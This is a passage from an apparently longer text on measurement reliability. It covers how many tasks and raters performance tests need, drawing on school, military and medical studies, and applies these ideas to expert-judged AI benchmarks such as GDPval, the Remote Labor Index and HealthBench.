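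A coefficient also depends on who takes the test. Suppose the firm had already dismissed its weakest trainees and moved its strongest to another department, so that var(p) fell from 0.30 to 0.10. Fifteen tasks with one rater would then give a coefficient of 0.60 rather than 0.82, although the test would measure each trainee as precisely as before. Brennan therefore recommends also looking at the standard error of measurement, the square root of the error variance, which is in the same units as the marks and doesn't depend on the spread of the group.

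### Results from schools and the armed forces

Shavelson and colleagues estimated these components for five data sets, three from schools and two from the military trials of the 1980s. In one task from the mathematics study, pupils had to describe a green rectangle over the telephone so that a friend could draw it. In another, they had to choose a fence for a dog run and defend the choice. The Marine Corps had riflemen give first aid, install a field telephone and set up a landing zone for helicopters. The interaction column gives the test-taker-by-task interaction as a percentage of the total variance in single scores.

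| Data | Test takers | Tasks | Interaction | Coefficient for one task and one rater | Tasks needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science | about 50 | 2 | 82% | 0.15 | 23 |
| School mathematics | 105 | 3 | 49% | 0.21 | 15 |
| California science test | 120 | 5 | 48% | 0.32 | 8 |
| Navy machinist's mates | 26 | 11 | 60% | 0.19 | 17 |
| Marine Corps riflemen | 150 | 35 | 55% | 0.12 | 35 |

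In all five, the interaction was the largest source of error, and the components for raters were zero or negligible. The individual figures are imprecise. The 82% comes from only two tasks, sow bugs and paper towels, and a different pair could have given quite a different result. Shavelson and colleagues suggest that the two science studies differ so much because the California tasks prescribed the steps, whereas pupils in the other study had to plan their own investigations. If that is right, interactions may be largest on the most open-ended tasks, though the pupils in the two studies also differed.

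The last column follows almost directly from the one before it. When rater effects are negligible, the error variance is inversely proportional to the number of tasks, and a test whose single-task coefficient is g needs 4(1 − g)/g tasks to reach 0.80. This formula gives 23, 15 and 17 tasks for school science, mathematics and the Navy, and between 8 and 9 for California. For the Marine Corps it gives 29, not the 35 in the table. A rifleman-by-rater component of half a percent would explain the difference. Adding tasks does not reduce that component, so it can be negligible in a short test and still matter once many tasks have reduced the rest of the error.

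Shavelson gives the full breakdown of the variance in the Navy's scores. Two examiners, retired non-commissioned officers who had once done the job, watched each sailor carry out 11 tasks in a ship's engine room and marked every step right or wrong. Differences between sailors made up 14% of the variance, differences in task difficulty 22%, and the sailor-by-task interaction 60%. Differences between examiners added no measurable variance. With one examiner, the relative coefficient was 0.72. A second examiner would not have improved it, but six more tasks would have raised it to 0.80. If the Navy wanted to know how competent each sailor was, rather than who was best, differences in task difficulty would also count as error. The absolute coefficient for 11 tasks would then be 0.65, and the Navy would need about 24 tasks to reach 0.80.

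These results surprised the researchers, who had expected examiners to disagree about complicated work that they watched in real time. The agreement is easier to understand given that the raters were trained and either ticked off steps or applied a rubric to short answers. The near-zero rater components therefore do not apply to open-ended professional work, on which raters agree much less.

Multiple-choice tests also need many questions. Shavelson and colleagues point out that a multiple-choice science test typically has about 40, but they estimate that completing enough of California's performance tasks would take two and a half hours.

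Longer tasks do not remove the need for many tasks, because a pupil's performance on one task reveals fairly little about how they will do on the next. Linn, Burton and colleagues (1995), in *Generalizability of New Standards Project 1993 Pilot Study Tasks in Mathematics*, analysed six sets of tasks that took one to three hours each and asked for graphs, figures and written explanations. Even the best set would have required eight tasks, with two raters for each, to reach an absolute coefficient of 0.80, which means between 8 and 24 hours of testing. For another set, fifteen tasks would not have been enough. The groups were small, from 37 to 63 pupils, so the numbers for any one set are uncertain, but the variance components ranked in much the same order as in other studies.

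Averaging over a whole school doesn't help much either. Using data from 15 Californian schools, Shavelson and colleagues estimated that a tester would have to give about 50 pupils 15 tasks each, or about 100 pupils 12 tasks each, to get an absolute coefficient of 0.80 for a school's average. To rank the schools, the tester would need to give 100 pupils only five tasks each.

If AI systems varied from task to task as much as these people did, GDPval's 30 tasks per occupation would usually be enough to rank the systems within that occupation. The five tasks per occupation in its open set would give coefficients between about 0.4 and 0.7.

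### Enough for which decision

The 0.80 convention suits rankings better than pass marks. On California's scale from 0 to 4, Brennan calculates that a 95% confidence interval two points wide requires only three tasks with one rater. Halving the width takes 12 tasks with one rater, or about 10 with three. The fourfold increase with one rater is roughly what we would expect, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks.

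Deciding whether someone passes takes even more tasks when their score is near the pass mark. Suppose the pass mark on the same scale is 2 and pupils do eight tasks. To be 95% confident of a decision, an examiner can pass only those who score at least 2.6 and fail only those who score 1.4 or less. The examiner can't decide about anyone in between, a range that covers almost a third of the scale. Linn and colleagues therefore consider the standard error more relevant than the coefficient to a project that judges pupils against a standard. Eight tasks may be plenty if nearly everyone scores 0.5 or 3.5, but far too few if most people score around 2.

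### Whether skill on one case predicts skill on the next

Medical researchers had run into the same difficulty. In the early 1970s, groups at Michigan State University and McMaster University watched doctors and students interview standardised patients and asked them to explain their thinking, hoping to find the general skill of clinical problem-solving. Norman (2005), in *Research in clinical reasoning*, reports that experts and novices worked in about the same way. They thought of a few possible diagnoses within minutes and then gathered facts to test them, but the experts had better ideas about the diagnosis. Success on one case poorly predicted success on another, with correlations typically between 0.1 and 0.3. Arthur Elstein and colleagues, who published the Michigan State work in 1978, called this content specificity, though later writers mostly call it case specificity.

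The correlation between two cases roughly equals the coefficient for a one-case test, so the formula 4(1 − g)/g applies here too. A correlation of 0.3 implies that an examiner needs 9 or 10 cases for a coefficient of 0.80, and a correlation of 0.1 implies 36. This range is close to the 8 to 35 tasks for schools and the armed forces, even though the people and their work were very different.

*Objective Structured Clinical Examinations (OSCEs), psychiatry and the Clinical assessment of Skills* reviews the station-based examinations that medical schools use, and reports reliability coefficients from 0.4 to 0.85, most of them between 0.5 and 0.6. Such examinations usually have to last at least four hours to be reliable. One for trainee surgeons exceeded 0.80 in three hours by running 38 stations, which left about four and a half minutes for each. That is long enough to tie a knot or read an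 X-ray, but testing a whole consultation would require fewer stations or a longer day.

Norman concluded from the early studies that diagnosis depends mainly on knowledge of the particular disease rather than on a general skill. This is plausible, but low correlations between cases do not establish it, and three papers from 2006 and 2007 disputed parts of it.

The most direct challenge came from Norman himself. *How specific is case specificity?* (Norman, Bordage and colleagues, 2006) analysed three examinations that 6,342 graduating medical students had taken in Canada. Each had about 35 written cases, followed by questions on matters such as diagnosis and treatment. About 80% of the error variance came from questions within cases. The student-by-question interaction within cases had an average variance of 0.1106, against 0.0195 for the student-by-case interaction. A student who made the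 right diagnosis might well choose the wrong drug for the same patient. If skill were specific to the case, a student who answered one question about a case well would tend to answer the others well too.

An examiner can also use these two components to decide how to divide the time between new cases and more questions per case. Three questions about one case leave an error variance of 0.0195 + 0.1106/3, or 0.056, while three questions about three different cases leave (0.0195 + 0.1106)/3, or 0.043. Using more cases therefore reduces error for the same number of questions, but students need time to read each case. Norman and colleagues found that two or three questions per case made the best use of a fixed period, although the choice mattered little, with reliability ranging only from 0.541 to 0.579. A Korean study of an examination with eight live stations, *Acceptability of the 8-case objective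 structured clinical examination of medical students*, found a similar pattern. Cases accounted for at most 2.03% of the variance, and the coefficient exceeded 0.70 once the stations had more than 21 scored items on average.

This may not apply to long pieces of work, because the Canadian questions were short and fairly separate. It would help testers if it did, since writing twenty criteria for a rubric takes much less work than writing twenty tasks. But in a tax memo, one misread section of the code can spoil the calculation, the advice and the covering letter, and a rater who marks all three then records the same mistake three times. How much extra criteria help depends on how independent the errors on them are, and testers can learn this only by estimating the variance components for the work in question.

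Kreiter and Bergus (2007), in *Case Specificity*, raise the more basic question of whether case specificity is real or just measurement error. When an examiner uses a checklist to score ten minutes with an actor, the score is noisy, and noise weakens the correlation between cases. If half the variance in each case's score is noise, an observed correlation of 0.2 between two cases corresponds to an underlying correlation of 0.4. Wimmers, Splinter and colleagues (2007), in *Clinical competence*, add evidence that general problem-solving ability contributes to examination results alongside specific knowledge.

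An examiner deciding how many cases to set doesn't need to settle whether a student's results vary because of gaps in knowledge or noisy scoring, since adding cases averages out both. The distinction matters to someone who wants a cheaper remedy, because better scoring would reduce noise but not gaps in knowledge.

### Tasks or occasions

A trainee who writes a poor memo about an inheritance may know little about inheritances, or he may have overlooked a line that morning and would have written a good memo the following week. If each trainee does each task only once, the tester can't tell which it was. In 1997 Cronbach, Robert Linn, Robert Brennan and Edward Haertel raised this objection to the task-sampling results. Almost all the studies had tested people on a single occasion, so the figure they reported as var(pt) was var(pt) + var(pto), where var(pto) is how much a person's result on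 a particular task changes from one occasion to another.

Shavelson and colleagues had 26 pupils do the sow bug and paper towel tasks in May and again in October, and two raters scored their notebooks. The pupil-by-task interaction accounted for 32% of the variance and the pupil-by-task-by-occasion interaction for 59%. Differences between pupils accounted for just 4%, partly because nearly all of them did well, and the coefficient for one task, one rater and one occasion was only 0.04.

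In 1999 the same group largely conceded the objection in a reanalysis, *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, which found that tasks and occasions both contributed to the variance they had earlier attributed to tasks. In the version of the results that Shavelson printed in 2010, the pupil-by-task component is 26% of the variance and the pupil-by-task-by-occasion component is 31%. If the pupils had been tested on only one day, both components would have been attributed to the tasks, although more than half of that combined variance came from changes between occasions. The pupil-by-occasion component was zero, so pupils did not have good or bad days in general, but one did better on the bugs in May and on the towels in October, and another did the reverse.

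There is little evidence, because few researchers have the resources to test people twice. *On the Assessment of Science Achievement* (Shavelson and Ruiz-Primo, 1998) describes the study of these pupils as perhaps the only such study of science performance assessments. Brennan cites a later study by Webb, Schlackman and Sugrue with a similar pattern, but warns against drawing general conclusions from so few studies. Still, it would be surprising if people's performance on a complicated task did not vary at all from week to week.

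The objection leaves the estimates of how many tasks a tester needs more or less intact. With no occasions, the error from tasks and occasions is

var(pt)/nt + var(po)/no + var(pto)/(nt·no)

and if there is only one occasion, more tasks reduce the last term exactly as they reduce the first. A tester who gives all the tasks in one day still needs 8 to 35 of them.

Repeating the same tasks helps when performance varies between occasions. Suppose that the 0.50 in the trainee example consists of 0.20 for the trainee-by-task interaction and 0.30 for changes between occasions. Five memos, each written once and scored by one rater, give a coefficient of 0.66. If the trainees write the same five memos on three occasions, it rises to 0.77. Adding ten new tasks instead would raise it to 0.82, because new tasks average out both kinds of variation. But repeating a task can be the better choice because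 nobody has to write a new one. Repetition is less suitable for people, who remember the task, than for a program that starts afresh each time.

The reanalysis also overturned a 1993 conclusion by Shavelson and colleagues that computer simulations of the science tasks were not interchangeable with watching pupils do them. It found that simulations were as interchangeable with observation as pupils' notebooks were, and attributed the modest correlations between formats to how much pupils' performance varied across tasks and occasions. Such variation can make two tests of the same ability appear to measure different abilities.

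### Making the tasks more alike

A test made of similar tasks would need fewer of them to reach a given coefficient. Brennan notes that if every task is a slight modification of the others, the test-taker-by-task interaction probably falls and the coefficient rises. He adds that the score then describes a narrower domain, a drawback specialists call the reliability-validity paradox.

The trainee example shows how large the effect might be. Suppose that, of the interaction of 0.50, 0.40 comes from trainees being better at some tax topics than others, and 0.10 from variation between memos on the same topic. A test with five memos on five randomly chosen topics, and three raters, still has a coefficient of 0.72. If all five memos are about home offices instead, each trainee's strength or weakness on that topic affects every memo. It is then counted as part of what the test measures instead of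 as error, and the coefficient rises to 0.95.

That figure is accurate for home-office work, but the same test is a much worse measure of tax work in general than the one it replaced. A tester who wanted to measure tax work in general and compared the two published coefficients would choose the wrong test. The differences in general tax ability are still 0.30, but the 0.40 for topics is now error that adding more home-office memos does not reduce. The coefficient for tax work as a whole is therefore 0.30/0.74, or 0.41, and even a thousand home-office memos would not raise it above 0.43.

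How much narrowing raises the coefficient, and how much damage it does, depends on how the interaction divides. If only 0.10 comes from topics and 0.40 from variation between memos on the same topic, the home-office test has a coefficient of 0.80 for home-office work and 0.60 for tax work. There is some evidence that real tasks can be like this. Shavelson and colleagues looked at six very similar versions of the sealed-box task and found that the pupil-by-box interaction was still the main source of error. Because pupils attempted each box only once, that interaction also included random error.

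Defining the domain more narrowly is reasonable if the narrow domain is the one that matters. A firm that wants help only with home offices should test only questions about home offices. Brennan requires the tester to specify and defend the domain, because the theory doesn't determine how wide it should be. It is a mistake to narrow the tasks just to raise the coefficient and still call the result a score for tax work.

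For a tester who wants to cover the whole domain, Shavelson and Ruiz-Primo recommend sampling more tasks, stratifying the domain, or both. According to the 1999 paper, stratifying may achieve less than its authors had once hoped, because sorting tasks into similar groups doesn't address variation in how well the same person does the same task on different days. For example, a trainee might write a good memo on Tuesday and a bad one from the same facts on Friday.

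## How consistently expert panels score

Experts on panels that judge open-ended professional work often disagree. Two accountants, for example, can give the same tax memo different marks. The armed forces' examiners of the 1980s hardly ever differed in this way. Published agreement figures are also easy to misread, because two raters who gave verdicts at random could still agree most of the time.

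### Three scoring formats

Mazeika and colleagues used holistic scoring for the Remote Labor Index. Each rater studies the brief, compares the agent's whole deliverable with the freelancer's, and decides whether a reasonable client would reject the agent's work, accept it, or accept it as better than the freelancer's. The rater also justifies the decision in writing. A project counts as automated if most of its raters think the client would accept the agent's work.

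With a rubric, experts do much of the judging before anyone sees a deliverable. They write criteria, such as "explains that the client must use the room only for business", and assign points to each. Raters then mark each criterion separately, and the tester adds up the points. The choice of points matters, since a rubric that gives two points for the right deduction and eight for layout mostly rewards layout. HealthBench, a test of health advice that OpenAI released in 2025, has 48,562 physician-written criteria for 5,000 conversations, according to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), another medical benchmark. Some criteria carry negative points.

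Testers can also combine the two formats. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025), two raters scored 120 pieces of writing by learners of Chinese. They gave each piece an overall score from 0 to 6, then separate scores for task completion, delivery and language use.

In GDPval's pairwise comparisons, raters see the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then rank the deliverables and give their reasons. Patwardhan and colleagues report that a comparison took over an hour on average. They removed model names from the files but did not change the style, so some raters may have guessed which work came from a model.

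A tester can combine many such comparisons into a single scale. The Remote Labor Index uses an Elo scale, like the one used to rate chess players, on which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. The freelancers' work is fixed at 1,000. Manus, the best agent in the first results, scored 509, which implies odds of about 17 to 1 against it, or a success rate of 5.6%, although the panel passed only 2.5% of its projects. The two figures can differ because the scale has to fit all the comparisons between agents as well as those with freelancers.

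Raters who compare outputs in pairs don't need to hold a constant standard, since a strict accountant is strict with both memos. The drawback is that a comparison shows only which memo is better, and the better one may still be too poor to send to a client.

### Common rater errors

Some scoring errors are haphazard, as when a tired rater overlooks a page, but others follow a pattern. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) describes two such patterns. One is severity or leniency, where a rater gives lower or higher marks than colleagues do to work of every quality. The other is using only the middle of the scale, which gives excellent and terrible work similar marks.

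Scorers can differ widely in how severe they are. *EvidenceAgentBench* cites an evaluation programme in which two people scored the same batches of work and their scores differed by 0.79 standard deviations. If each had scored a different system, the tester could easily have mistaken that gap for a difference between the systems.

A halo effect occurs when a rater's general impression, or one striking feature, affects the marks for everything else. An accountant who admires a memo's prose may also mark its calculations generously. Scoring order can encourage this. Song and colleagues' raters settled on an overall score first, which may have influenced the three separate scores that followed.

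Severity can also drift over time, which is why *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends monitoring it. Drift is a particular problem in AI evaluation because new systems are released so often. If a panel becomes more lenient between marking one model in March and its successor in October, the successor will seem to have improved more than it has. A tester can check for this by mixing some of the March deliverables into the October batch.

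### Why raters disagree about essays but not checklists

In 1961 Paul Diederich, John French and Sydell Carlton asked 53 readers to sort 300 essays by first-year college students into nine grades. The readers came from six fields and included English teachers, lawyers and business executives. They had no list of criteria. Of the 300 essays, 101 received all nine grades, and every essay received at least five different grades. The median correlation between two readers was 0.31. By the formula used above for tasks, a tester would need to average the grades of about nine such readers to reach a coefficient of 0.80.

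Thirty years later, Vermont asked teachers to score portfolios of pupils' mathematics and writing against a common rubric. Daniel Koretz and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, found that even with this rubric, correlations between raters in 1992 averaged only 0.33 to 0.43, depending on the subject and grade. In the military and school science tests, by contrast, raters added almost no variance.

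Part of the explanation is what the raters had to decide. A naval examiner who marks whether a sailor closed a valve does not have to decide how much the valve matters, because whoever wrote the checklist has already done that. Diederich and his colleagues found that their essay readers fell into groups that valued different things, such as ideas, organisation or correct grammar. Two readers could notice the same strengths and weaknesses in an essay and still grade it differently.

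The Vermont raters had criteria, but each portfolio contained different pieces of work, so they had to stretch general descriptions to fit them all. The naval examiners, by contrast, had watched every sailor do the same 11 tasks. Many of the Vermont teachers also had limited practice with the scales. Scoring became more consistent the next year for mathematics portfolios, but its consistency improved little for writing.

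Professional work lies between these cases. An accountant can check some features of a tax memo, such as the amount of a deduction, but has to judge others, such as whether the advice is too cautious.

### Training, adjudication and correction for severity

Large examination programmes train raters on sample answers that senior raters have already agreed marks for. Trainees then mark more samples and can start real scoring only once their marks are close enough to the agreed ones. In double scoring, two people mark the same work without seeing each other's marks. If the two marks are too far apart, a third rater, often a more senior one, decides. This is called adjudication.

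The Remote Labor Index followed a similar procedure. Mazeika and colleagues gave raters videos and written instructions that covered common failures in AI work, such as images full of unreadable text. They also told raters to overlook minor flaws in an agent's work that the freelancer's work also had. Majority votes settled disagreements. Voting removes many random errors, but not mistakes that the raters share. If three raters each misjudge 10% of projects, independently of one another, the majority is wrong on only 2.8%.

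A tester can also correct marks for severity after the event. The usual tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which the statistician Mike Linacre published in 1989. For a memo marked on a scale with several steps, it states that

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − λ − τ_k

where P_k is the probability that the memo gets mark k, and P_(k−1) the probability that it gets the mark just below. The quality of the memo is θ, the difficulty of the criterion δ, the severity of the rater λ, and the difficulty of that particular step on the scale τ_k. Suppose a rater of average severity (λ = 0) is equally likely to give a memo a 4 or a 3. For a rater with a severity of 1, the odds of a 4 rather than a 3 fall to e⁻¹, or 0.37, so this rater gives the 3 about 2.7 times as often as the 4. Once the model has estimated λ from many marks, it can estimate what an average rater would have thought of the memo. In the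 version that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish use, each rater has separate values of τ, which also reveal who avoids the ends of the scale.

Correcting for rater severity works only if raters score some of the same outputs. If one accountant marks all of system A's memos and another marks all of system B's, no statistical model can separate the severity of the raters from the quality of the systems. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend collecting several ratings for each output, with raters linked through outputs they have in common.

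Researchers tested the method on an OpenAI dataset in which 15 trained raters scored summaries of news articles on seven-point scales. The summaries came from 19 sources, most of them language models. Where two raters had scored the same summary, their chance-corrected agreement ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for factual accuracy. In the raw averages, a model called T5 had the highest score of any model. After the method's correction, two models trained on human feedback scored higher than both T5 and the summaries written by people.

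Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some systems had looked strong only because lenient raters scored them. This is hard to reconcile with their data, because most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they saw. A severe rater would have lowered the marks of all 19 sources alike and barely changed their order. The researchers also fitted the model separately for each source, after failing to estimate a version that covered all the sources together, so the scales may not be comparable. The analysis is best read as a proof of concept, which is what they call it. Correcting for rater severity should matter most when different people grade different systems, as often happens when a tester adds new models to an old benchmark.

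### GDPval and agreement beyond chance

GDPval's experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time, by a measure that gives partial credit. Patwardhan and colleagues score each verdict as 1 if the rater prefers the model's deliverable, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the rater prefers the human expert's. The agreement between two raters with scores H₁ and H₂ is

1 − |H₁ − H₂|

which is 1 for the same verdict, 0 for opposite verdicts, and 0.5 if only one of the raters calls a tie. The team averaged this over all pairs of raters who had graded the same deliverable, and then over deliverables.

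Raters who never opened the files would also agree quite often. Suppose that two raters independently choose the model 40% of the time, a tie 10% of the time and the human expert 50% of the time. They give opposite verdicts with probability 2 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.40, and exactly one of them calls a tie with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.18. Their average agreement is therefore 1 − 0.40 − 0.18/2, or 51%. Chance-corrected agreement is the share of the remaining distance that the real raters covered:

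(observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.708 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.40

The result is 0 for raters who agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 for raters who always agree. The GDPval experts' verdicts clearly reflect real qualities of the work, but one expert's verdict on one deliverable is weak evidence.

The rates of 40%, 10% and 50% roughly fit the strongest model in the original results, Claude Opus 4.1, which won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. The 70.8% agreement also covers weaker models, for which chance agreement is higher because raters nearly always prefer the human expert. Chance agreement is 78% for a model that wins 10% of the time and ties 5%. The true chance-corrected figure for the whole set is therefore probably somewhat below 0.40. For the same reason, the higher raw agreement that Patwardhan and colleagues found for weak models doesn't show that raters judged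 those models more reliably.

Patwardhan and colleagues decided against standard statistics such as Cohen's kappa, the best-known measure of chance-corrected agreement, because their verdicts are ordered, with a tie in the middle. Kappa has weighted versions for ordered verdicts, including the one calculated above. *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (2026) uses another. In that study, two people rated 30 pieces of surgical feedback on carefully defined scales, and their weighted kappa was 0.72 to 0.79 on several of them. The margins of error are wide (0.46 to 0.91 for one scale) because there were so few items, but the result suggests that raters can agree much better on a narrow judgement than on a whole professional deliverable.

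Single verdicts are also uncertain. When OpenAI asked other experts to examine GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the human expert's, they judged GPT-5's work to be better in 23% of their ratings.

Averaging over many tasks removes much of this uncertainty, but random mistakes in win-or-lose verdicts don't cancel completely. Suppose, ignoring ties, that a model deserves to win 10% of its comparisons and raters pick the wrong deliverable 15% of the time. They turn many more deserved losses into wins than the reverse, so the model's measured win rate is 0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90 × 0.15, or 22%. Such mistakes pull win rates towards 50%, which makes weak models look better than they are and would make a model that deserved to win most of the time look worse.

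### The Remote Labor Index and rare successes

The Remote Labor Index reports 94.4% agreement on whether an agent's work is acceptable, compared with GDPval's 70.8%. But nearly all the work failed, so raters could agree this often by chance. Two raters who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time, both passing a project 0.06% of the time and both failing it 95.06% of the time.

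According to the appendix of Mazeika and colleagues, the team revised the instructions and audited the raters until agreement reached at least 85% on a random subset of projects. Agreement reached 94.4% under the final instructions. It is unclear what this figure measures, because the paper gives no formula. It may refer to agreement between pairs of raters or with the majority, and it may count two verdicts or three. The paper also gives no correction for chance.

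If 94.4% is the share of rater pairs that agreed on pass or fail, then exactly one of the two raters passed the work in the other 5.6% of cases. The average rater must therefore have passed at least 2.8% of the work, which is more than the best agent's final score. This could easily happen, since the published rates come after majority votes and an audit of every pass. The table shows what 94.4% agreement would mean if raters passed different shares of the work.

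| Share that each rater passes | Agreement by chance | Chance-corrected agreement | Share of one rater's passes that the other confirms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8% | 94.6% | about 0 | 0% |
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.41 | 44% |
| 10% | 82.0% | 0.69 | 72% |
| 15.8% | 73.4% | 0.79 | 82% |

So 94.4% is compatible with almost any level of agreement from chance to good. The individual verdicts would show where in that range the panels fall. The last column may be the most useful statistic to publish, because the automation rate depends on the few deliverables that at least one expert passed.

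Some statisticians object that kappa is unfairly low when one verdict is much more common than the other. *EvidenceAgentBench* therefore also reports Gwet's AC1, which, for two verdicts, sets chance agreement at 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of passes. This estimate is small when nearly everything fails, so AC1 would be 0.94 in the first row of the table, while kappa is about zero. AC1 is a reasonable summary of how often raters reach the same verdict, and they do agree that most of the work is unacceptable. Kappa and the last column are more informative about whether raters pick out the same successes.

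The team's own checks are better evidence. The authors audited every deliverable that the raters had passed. Two of them also judged work from 50 random projects and found no case in which the raters had wrongly failed an agent. The paper notes that the error rate could still be as high as 5.8%. Because the raters failed nearly all the work, an error rate of 5.8% among those failures would hide successes on almost 6% of all projects, and the best agent's true success rate could be about 8% rather than 2.5%. The checks are therefore good evidence that the agents failed on more than nine projects in ten. They are little help in ranking the agents, since the gap between the best (2.5%) and the worst (0.8%) is only four projects out of 240.

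Agents have since improved. A later version of Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard has a top score of 15.8% but still lists agreement as 94.4%. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as agents' work became more complex. Agreement of 94.4% for the top system would now be impressive, but only a new measurement could show whether it is still that high.

The raters agreed less when they compared two agents' work. They gave the same one of three verdicts 56.9% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues put chance agreement at 33%, which assumes that all three verdicts are equally common and implies a chance-corrected agreement of about 0.36. Raters gave opposite preferences only 5.9% of the time, and in the remaining 37.2% of cases only one of them called a tie. GDPval's formula would give half credit for those cases, raising agreement to 75.5%. That is higher than the 70.8%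 published for GDPval's raters, so the published 56.9% and 70.8% are not directly comparable.

### Physicians and rubrics in HealthBench

Mazeika and colleagues tried rubrics first but gave them up because they found that a deliverable could meet every item on a project's rubric and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design, where much of what matters is hard to specify. Holistic scoring also let raters go straight to a serious flaw. An evaluation took 11.4 minutes on average, and would probably have taken longer with a long rubric. The argument for holistic scoring is persuasive when the task is a logo or an animation, but weaker for a tax memo, where much of the quality depends on points an accountant can list in advance.

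HealthBench shows that experts using a rubric still disagree, even in medicine, where they share a large body of knowledge. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether a model's response met a given criterion. The verdicts cover 34 criteria and 29,511 cases, each pairing one response with one criterion. Two physicians judged most cases, and physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

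The physicians thus agreed unanimously on 77.5% of cases. But they judged criteria to be met 77% of the time, so two physicians answering at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. If we treat every case as having two physicians, chance-corrected agreement is roughly 0.36, close to the figure for GDPval. Scoring each response with yes-or-no questions did not produce the near-perfect agreement of the naval checklists, probably because many of the questions still call for judgement. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify the criteria by their wording, and about 70% were classed as value judgements rather than facts or procedures.

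Differences in how severely physicians scored were a minor problem. Differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in verdicts, compared with 15.8% for differences between criteria. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians cut the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. Correcting for severity, as a many-facet Rasch model does, would therefore have achieved very little.

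The remaining 81.8% of the variance includes real differences between responses that both physicians recognised, because Borgohain and Mariathas's model has no separate term for the case. They treat all of it as noise, which overstates the disagreement. The split rate roughly separates the two. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance due to disagreement within a case is half the probability that two raters differ, or about 0.11 out of a total of 0.18. Disagreement therefore makes up around 60% of the variance, and a little over 20% reflects differences between cases on which physicians agreed. The 60% is still large, and most of it comes from one physician being stricter on one response and another being stricter on the next, which adjusting for general strictness cannot remove.

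Some of the disagreement comes from the tasks. The odds of physicians disagreeing were about 2.5 times as high when a conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording, but no higher than usual when the medical question itself was unsettled. Task writers could reduce disagreement by supplying missing facts, unless the test is meant to show whether the model asks for them. The reduction would be small, since missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Physicians' specialties and the surface features of the text explained hardly any of it either.

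Physicians also disagree outside AI evaluation. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies agreed with the reference diagnosis 75.3% of the time overall and 48% on borderline cases. No scoring format can make panelists agree much more than their profession does, unless it avoids the questions on which the profession disagrees.

### More tasks or more raters

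Suppose a tester can collect 100 ratings, using either 100 tasks with one rater each or 50 tasks with two. Suppose also that 40% of the variance in single verdicts reflects differences between deliverables on which raters agree, and 60% reflects disagreement, which is about what GDPval's figures imply. The error variance of a system's average is then (0.4 + 0.6)/100, or 0.010, with 100 tasks and (0.4 + 0.6/2)/50, or 0.014, with 50. As with the trainees' memos, using more tasks is better, even though these raters disagree a lot, because each new task also brings a new rating. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) also found, in real data, that rankings of systems were consistently more stable when one rater scored each document than when two raters scored each of half as many documents.

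This assumes that tasks are free, but they can cost more than ratings. The best number of raters per task is then approximately

√[(disagreement variance / task variance) × (cost of a task / cost of a rating)]

In GDPval's open set, a human expert's deliverable cost an average of $361 in wages and a review of a model's deliverable cost $86, according to Patwardhan and colleagues. For a tester with only one model, the formula gives √(1.5 × 4.2), or about 2.5 raters per task. But a task can be reused, while every new model needs new ratings. Spread over the seven models in the original study, each task costs about $52 per model, and the best number of raters falls to one. The true cost of a task is higher because it includes recruiting the experts and checking their work, so two raters might still be reasonable. A tester who can't add tasks can reduce rating error only by adding raters.

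Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that adding raters is often more effective than adding items. They fixed the total number of ratings and simulated comparisons between two models, using the spread of opinion in real datasets of social media comments and chatbot conversations. Model A's answers had the same spread as the human raters' answers, and model B's were noisier. They then looked for the split between items and raters per item that most reliably showed A to be better.

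The best number of raters per item depended on how the models were compared with people. One or two usually worked best for measuring how often a model matched the majority verdict. Comparing the whole spread of opinion required more than ten, and in one case the best design had 120 raters for about eight comments. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, explain the difference by saying that a majority vote hides how divided people are, and only many raters per item can reveal it. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) likewise found that as many as 100 responses per item could make results more reproducible.

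These results are relevant to testing whether a chatbot reflects the range of public opinion about offensive remarks. They apply less well to tax memos, because a firm wants to know whether the memo is good, and an hour from each of ten accountants would cost far more than ten clicks on a comment. The simulation also creates model B by adding noise to model A on every item, so B has no strengths of its own. Real systems may do well on inheritances and badly on depreciation, and a test with eight tasks would be a poor way to find this out.

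One finding from this line of work does apply to expert panels. Simulations often treat each rating as though it came from a new person, but in practice the same few people rate many items, and their habits carry over from one item to the next. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for those habits, and the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20 for one dataset and from 40 to 100 for another. A panel of three accountants therefore reflects only three people's habits, even if they mark many memos.

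More raters per task are also worth paying for when the individual verdict matters, for example if a client will use the memo being scored. If the correlation between two single ratings is ρ, the average of k raters has a reliability of kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ). With ρ at 0.40, three raters give 0.67 and six give 0.80. *PainterBench* (2026), in which people rate the creativity of drawings by language models, applies the same rule with a target of 0.75. An earlier collection of drawings had a correlation of 0.39, which would have required five raters. *PainterBench* instead uses the low end of the plausible range from a pilot with 30 drawings, and settles on twelve raters.

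## What expert judges miss

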